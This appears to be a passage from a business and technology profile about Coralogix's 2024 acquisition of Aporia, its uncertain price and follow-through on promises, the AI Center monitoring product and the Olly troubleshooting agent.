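On 9 December 2024, CTech reported that another Israeli company, which it did not name, was in advanced talks to buy Aporia for "tens of millions of dollars" and would probably keep all its staff. On 23 December, Coralogix announced that it had bought Aporia.

### Why Coralogix wanted Aporia

Engineers use Coralogix to find out why their software is slow or broken. It analyzes telemetry, the data that programs produce about their own activity. When a shopper pays for a sofa online, each program involved writes log entries such as "card accepted". Metrics record how busy the servers are, and a trace records the payment's path from program to program and the time spent in each.

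A big online business produces so much telemetry that it is expensive to store and slow to search. Many tools make engineers wait while they build an index, which speeds up later searches. Coralogix analyses the data as it arrives, without an index, and its customers can keep old records in cheap Amazon storage instead of deleting them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Observability provider Coralogix nabs $200M investment* (2026).

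None of this would reveal that the shop's chatbot had promised the wrong delivery date, since a false answer triggers no error message. Xinhua's *Coralogix acquires AI observability platform Aporia* (2024) notes that Coralogix had no dedicated tools for monitoring AI systems before the deal. Ariel Assaraf, Coralogix's co-founder and chief executive, later said in MSSP Alert's *Coralogix Adds AI Monitoring to its Full-Stack Observability Platform* that ordinary observability follows "clear right-wrong signals", while AI works in "a shifting gray area". He also warned of attackers who make a model process huge amounts of text to run up its owner's bill.

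Aporia had the opposite gap. Its detectors might catch the false delivery date, but if the chatbot had invented the date because a database was down and it never received the delivery page, the evidence would be in the telemetry. In its announcement, Coralogix (2024) promised a single view of data pipelines, infrastructure, applications and AI systems, which would let the same engineer see both the false answer and its cause. Coralogix also had customers that Aporia would have had to win one at a time. Assaraf said that hundreds of AI teams already used its platform.

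### The price

CTech's *Coralogix acquires Aporia in $50M deal to boost AI system transparency* reports that the two companies put the price at an estimated $50 million, in a mix of cash and Coralogix shares. Coralogix's announcement gives no price. Verdict reported that the terms were not disclosed, and SiliconANGLE's *Coralogix acquires Aporia to enhance AI and machine learning observability* (2024) called the sum undisclosed. The $50 million is therefore a credible estimate from one newspaper, and the split between cash and shares is unknown.

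Aporia's investors did not necessarily all make money, because they had paid $30 million for only part of the company and the $50 million sale price was for all of it. Aporia did not publish its valuation, but if Tiger Global and the others got a fifth of the company for their $25 million in 2022, for example, they valued it at $125 million, more than twice the sale price.

How the money is divided also depends on the investors' contracts. Venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If Aporia's investors together owned 40% of the company, for example, the same $50 million could be divided in very different ways.

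| Investors' rights (hypothetical) | Investors receive | Founders and employees receive |
|---|---|---|
| No special rights | $20 million | $30 million |
| Their $30 million back, or 40% of the price | $30 million | $20 million |
| Their $30 million back, plus 40% of the rest | $38 million | $12 million |

The Coralogix shares complicate this further because their holders could not sell them on a stock exchange. Their starting value is also uncertain. CTech's report on the deal gave Coralogix's 2022 valuation as $900 million, but six months later its *Coralogix raises $115 million Series E at over $1 billion valuation* put the previous valuation at $650 million. Coralogix's valuation has risen in two further rounds since the deal, so anyone who kept the shares has probably seen them gain value. In November 2025 Assaraf spoke of beginning "our journey to become a public company" in Coralogix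 (2025), a press release about a new head of revenue. A listing would make the shares easier to sell.

### What Coralogix promised

Coralogix said it would set up a research centre called Coralogix AI, led by Hason and Gubkin, to work on problems such as AI transparency, security and control. It expected to invest tens of millions of dollars in the centre over two years, and said "the number of employees will be doubled" in the same period, which ends on 23 December 2026.

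Coralogix's AI research centre seems to exist, but its start is hard to date. In late February 2025, Coralogix (2025) was still saying that Hason and Gubkin would help launch it. The following month, chief technology officer Yoni Farin said in APMdigest's *Coralogix Launches AI Center* that buying Aporia had enabled the company to "establish our new AI Research Center". By June, according to Startups Magazine's *Coralogix raises $115M Series E and hits unicorn status*, he was talking about speeding up "the building" of a centre where engineers were already at work. He said they were studying how people would access and analyse data in the future. That is closer to product development than to the "fundamental problems in AI" mentioned in the original announcement.

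There is little public sign of research from the centre. In late November 2026, the recent articles in the AI section of Coralogix's blog were mostly product news and practical guides. One article compared how an AI agent performed with the same data in four storage systems, and also promoted Coralogix's own system. The centre may publish research elsewhere or be doing work that Coralogix has not made public.

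There is no public evidence that Coralogix's promised investment in the research centre reached tens of millions of dollars, though the company had the money. It raised $115 million in June 2025 and, according to CTech, planned to use a significant portion of it to expand the Aporia team and support its products. In June 2026, Coralogix (2026) announced another $200 million, bringing its total funding to $550 million, and listed its AI agent, Olly, among the things it would spend the money on. Neither announcement includes how much had gone to the research centre.

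The 2026 round valued Coralogix at $1.6 billion. The company's press release omits that figure, but *Coralogix raises USD $200 million to expand AI observability* (Tarre, 2026) cites it from correspondence that came with the announcement. SiliconANGLE reported that revenue had grown by more than 60% in a year. *Coralogix adds Macquarie Capital in Series F extension* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Coralogix extended the round in August to bring in Macquarie Capital, which would support its expansion in Australia and New Zealand. The amount is undisclosed.

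Coralogix did not make clear whether it planned to double the Aporia team or its whole workforce. Data Phoenix's *Coralogix acquired Aporia to offer a comprehensive observability platform to users* took it to mean the Aporia team, which is the more natural reading because the same sentence is about that team's move to Coralogix's offices. The target would then be about 50 people, but no headcount published since the deal shows whether the team reached it. If Coralogix meant its whole workforce, it has probably missed the target. Its Tel Aviv development centre had around 250 employees in June 2025, and a year later NEWSru.co.il's *Израильский стартап Coralogix мобилизовал $200 млн с оценкой $1,6 млрд* (2026) reported 300 in Israel, an increase of about a fifth.

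### Aporia's technology in a new product

Coralogix's promise to integrate Aporia's technology is the easiest to confirm. On 19 March 2025, less than three months after the purchase, Coralogix launched AI Center, which is a product and not the research centre. It includes Aporia's technology (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

AI Center runs evaluators on every prompt and response, and customers can write their own evaluators for a particular application. It also has dashboards for security risks such as prompt injection and leaked personal data, and it tracks how many tokens each user consumes. Model providers charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a sudden jump in usage can reveal the kind of attack Assaraf described.

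Hason, by then VP of AI, said that AI Center would help teams with "crossing the chasm from pilot to production", the argument he had made at Aporia. But the launch announcement describes software that detects and flags problems. It does not mention blocking or rewriting an answer before the user sees it, which had been the main attraction of Guardrails. Based on that description, AI Center is closer to Aporia's original monitoring business, extended to language models.

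AI Center was still in use in November 2026, when Coralogix added a page for monitoring the connections between AI agents and outside tools. The company also continued to work on guardrails. Another article on its blog describes how to test guardrail rules against live traffic before putting them into use, and how one such test caught a rule whose false alarms would have broken a working feature.

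### How Olly investigates a fault

Coralogix made Hason VP of AI in February 2025 and put him in charge of setting its AI strategy and carrying it out. Gubkin became VP of AI Engineering, responsible for infrastructure. The best-known product of their time there is Olly, an AI agent (a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal). Coralogix unveiled Olly in June 2025 and put it on general sale on 2 December.

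It is unclear how much of Olly is Hason's own work. Coralogix credited the Aporia purchase with "significantly advancing" Olly's development, which leaves open whether the project had begun before he arrived.

According to Restate, a supplier whose software Olly runs on, Olly builds a "semantic layer" for each customer before anyone asks a question. This layer describes what the customer's data means. Olly can also index the customer's program code. Without this preparation, a language model would have to guess whether a field called "dur" holds a duration in seconds or milliseconds.

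An engineer can then ask Olly in ordinary language why a service is slow. According to Coralogix's launch announcement (2025), Olly decides which data to examine, runs the queries, explains its decisions and recommends what to do next. A later update gave each conversation its own sandbox, an isolated workspace where Olly can run small programs on the results.

The announcement describes one customer case in some detail. Pacvue, which makes software for online advertising, had delays that came and went unpredictably. Michael Woodside, its director of DevOps (the team that keeps the software running), said that manual troubleshooting had not solved the problem. Olly analyzed two weeks of telemetry from the application, infrastructure and databases. It found that the processor of one database server, rented from Amazon, was overloaded, and traced this to "an indirect dependency we hadn't considered".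 The delays disappeared after the server was resized.

Woodside did not describe the individual queries, but the general method is familiar to engineers. A slow page may depend on a second program, which reads from a database that a third program also uses. The page's own servers look healthy, so an engineer has to list the times of the delays, look for a measurement that rises at the same times, and trace the chain of programs back to the source of the load. This is tedious across two weeks of records, and Woodside estimated that it would have taken his team days.

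This is a customer's statement that the vendor chose and published. Mitchell (2025), in *Coralogix unveils Olly to automate real-time observability tasks*, repeated it without independent evidence. If the account is accurate, the outcome supports the main diagnosis, since the delays stopped once the database had more capacity. It is weaker support for the indirect dependency, because a bigger server would have relieved the pressure whatever was causing it. Woodside didn't mention how long Olly took, or whether it had first suggested any wrong causes.

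Coralogix's claim that Olly works "without requiring prompting" needs qualifying. The company uses the claim to distinguish Olly from AI assistants, which its *AI Observability in 2026* defines as tools that react to a user's prompts and have little autonomy. Six months after the launch, however, SiliconANGLE described Olly as an assistant that administrators use by typing prompts. In Restate's undated case study, the team was "now extending" Olly from answering questions to analysing telemetry on its own, and Gubkin described automatic fault-finding as something "we want". By November 2026 Olly could run scheduled tasks and send the reports to Slack or email without a new prompt each time, though a person still had to set up the tasks.

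### From checking AI to building an agent

At Aporia, Hason sold protection against mistakes made by other companies' AI, and now his own team's agent, Olly, can make them too. If Olly identifies the wrong server as the cause of a fault, a customer may pay for a bigger server while the fault continues, and engineers lose time during an outage.

Its answers are also harder to check than a chatbot's. Guardrails could compare a promised delivery date with the shop's delivery page, but no document states the true cause of a new fault. Two measurements that rise together may both be effects of something else. A long investigation also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If an investigation needs ten correct steps in a row, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times).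 This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a good agent can notice a dead end and go back.

Developers elsewhere often limit this risk by keeping the chains short. *Measuring Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of agents in production take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Olly, according to its launch announcement, also recommends a repair and leaves the decision to people. Coralogix promises that Olly explains every decision, which fits the case for observability that Hason had made to Krietzberg. The queries and their results are the useful part of such an explanation because an engineer can run them again, while a language model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

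The Restate case study describes how Olly recovers from interruptions, a more ordinary part of reliability. Gubkin gave the example of indexing a 10-gigabyte collection of files. If indexing fails halfway, the software needs to continue from that point instead of starting again. Restate's software saves each completed step, including the language model's replies, so Olly can resume after a crash and a user who closes the browser can return to an investigation in progress. This makes Olly more likely to finish a job but doesn't affect whether its conclusion is right.

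Hason gave a half-hour talk, *What 500+ Production Environments Taught Us About Shipping AI Agents*, at a WeAreDevelopers congress in Berlin on 9 July 2026. It was based on running Olly for hundreds of organisations. In the abstract, he argued that an impressive demo has never been easier to build, but that shipping an agent to hundreds of production environments is "a completely different problem". He offered to show developers where to concentrate "before your users find the gaps for you". The abstract does not identify the gaps or include failure rates.

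The figure of 500 environments is only a rough measure of Olly's reach, because one organisation can have several environments. Coralogix had more than 5,000 customers at the time. It has since reported that 39% of sessions on its platform run through Olly or through two other channels that let customers' own AI agents and scripts query the data. That suggests real use of automated tools, but the figure combines all three. Neither number measures how often Olly finds the right cause, and Coralogix's launch announcement gives no accuracy figure.

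Hason was still VP of AI in August 2026, according to his WeAreDevelopers profile. The biography for his Berlin talk describes the job as covering the company's AI strategy, architecture and execution "across autonomous agents and enterprise AI".
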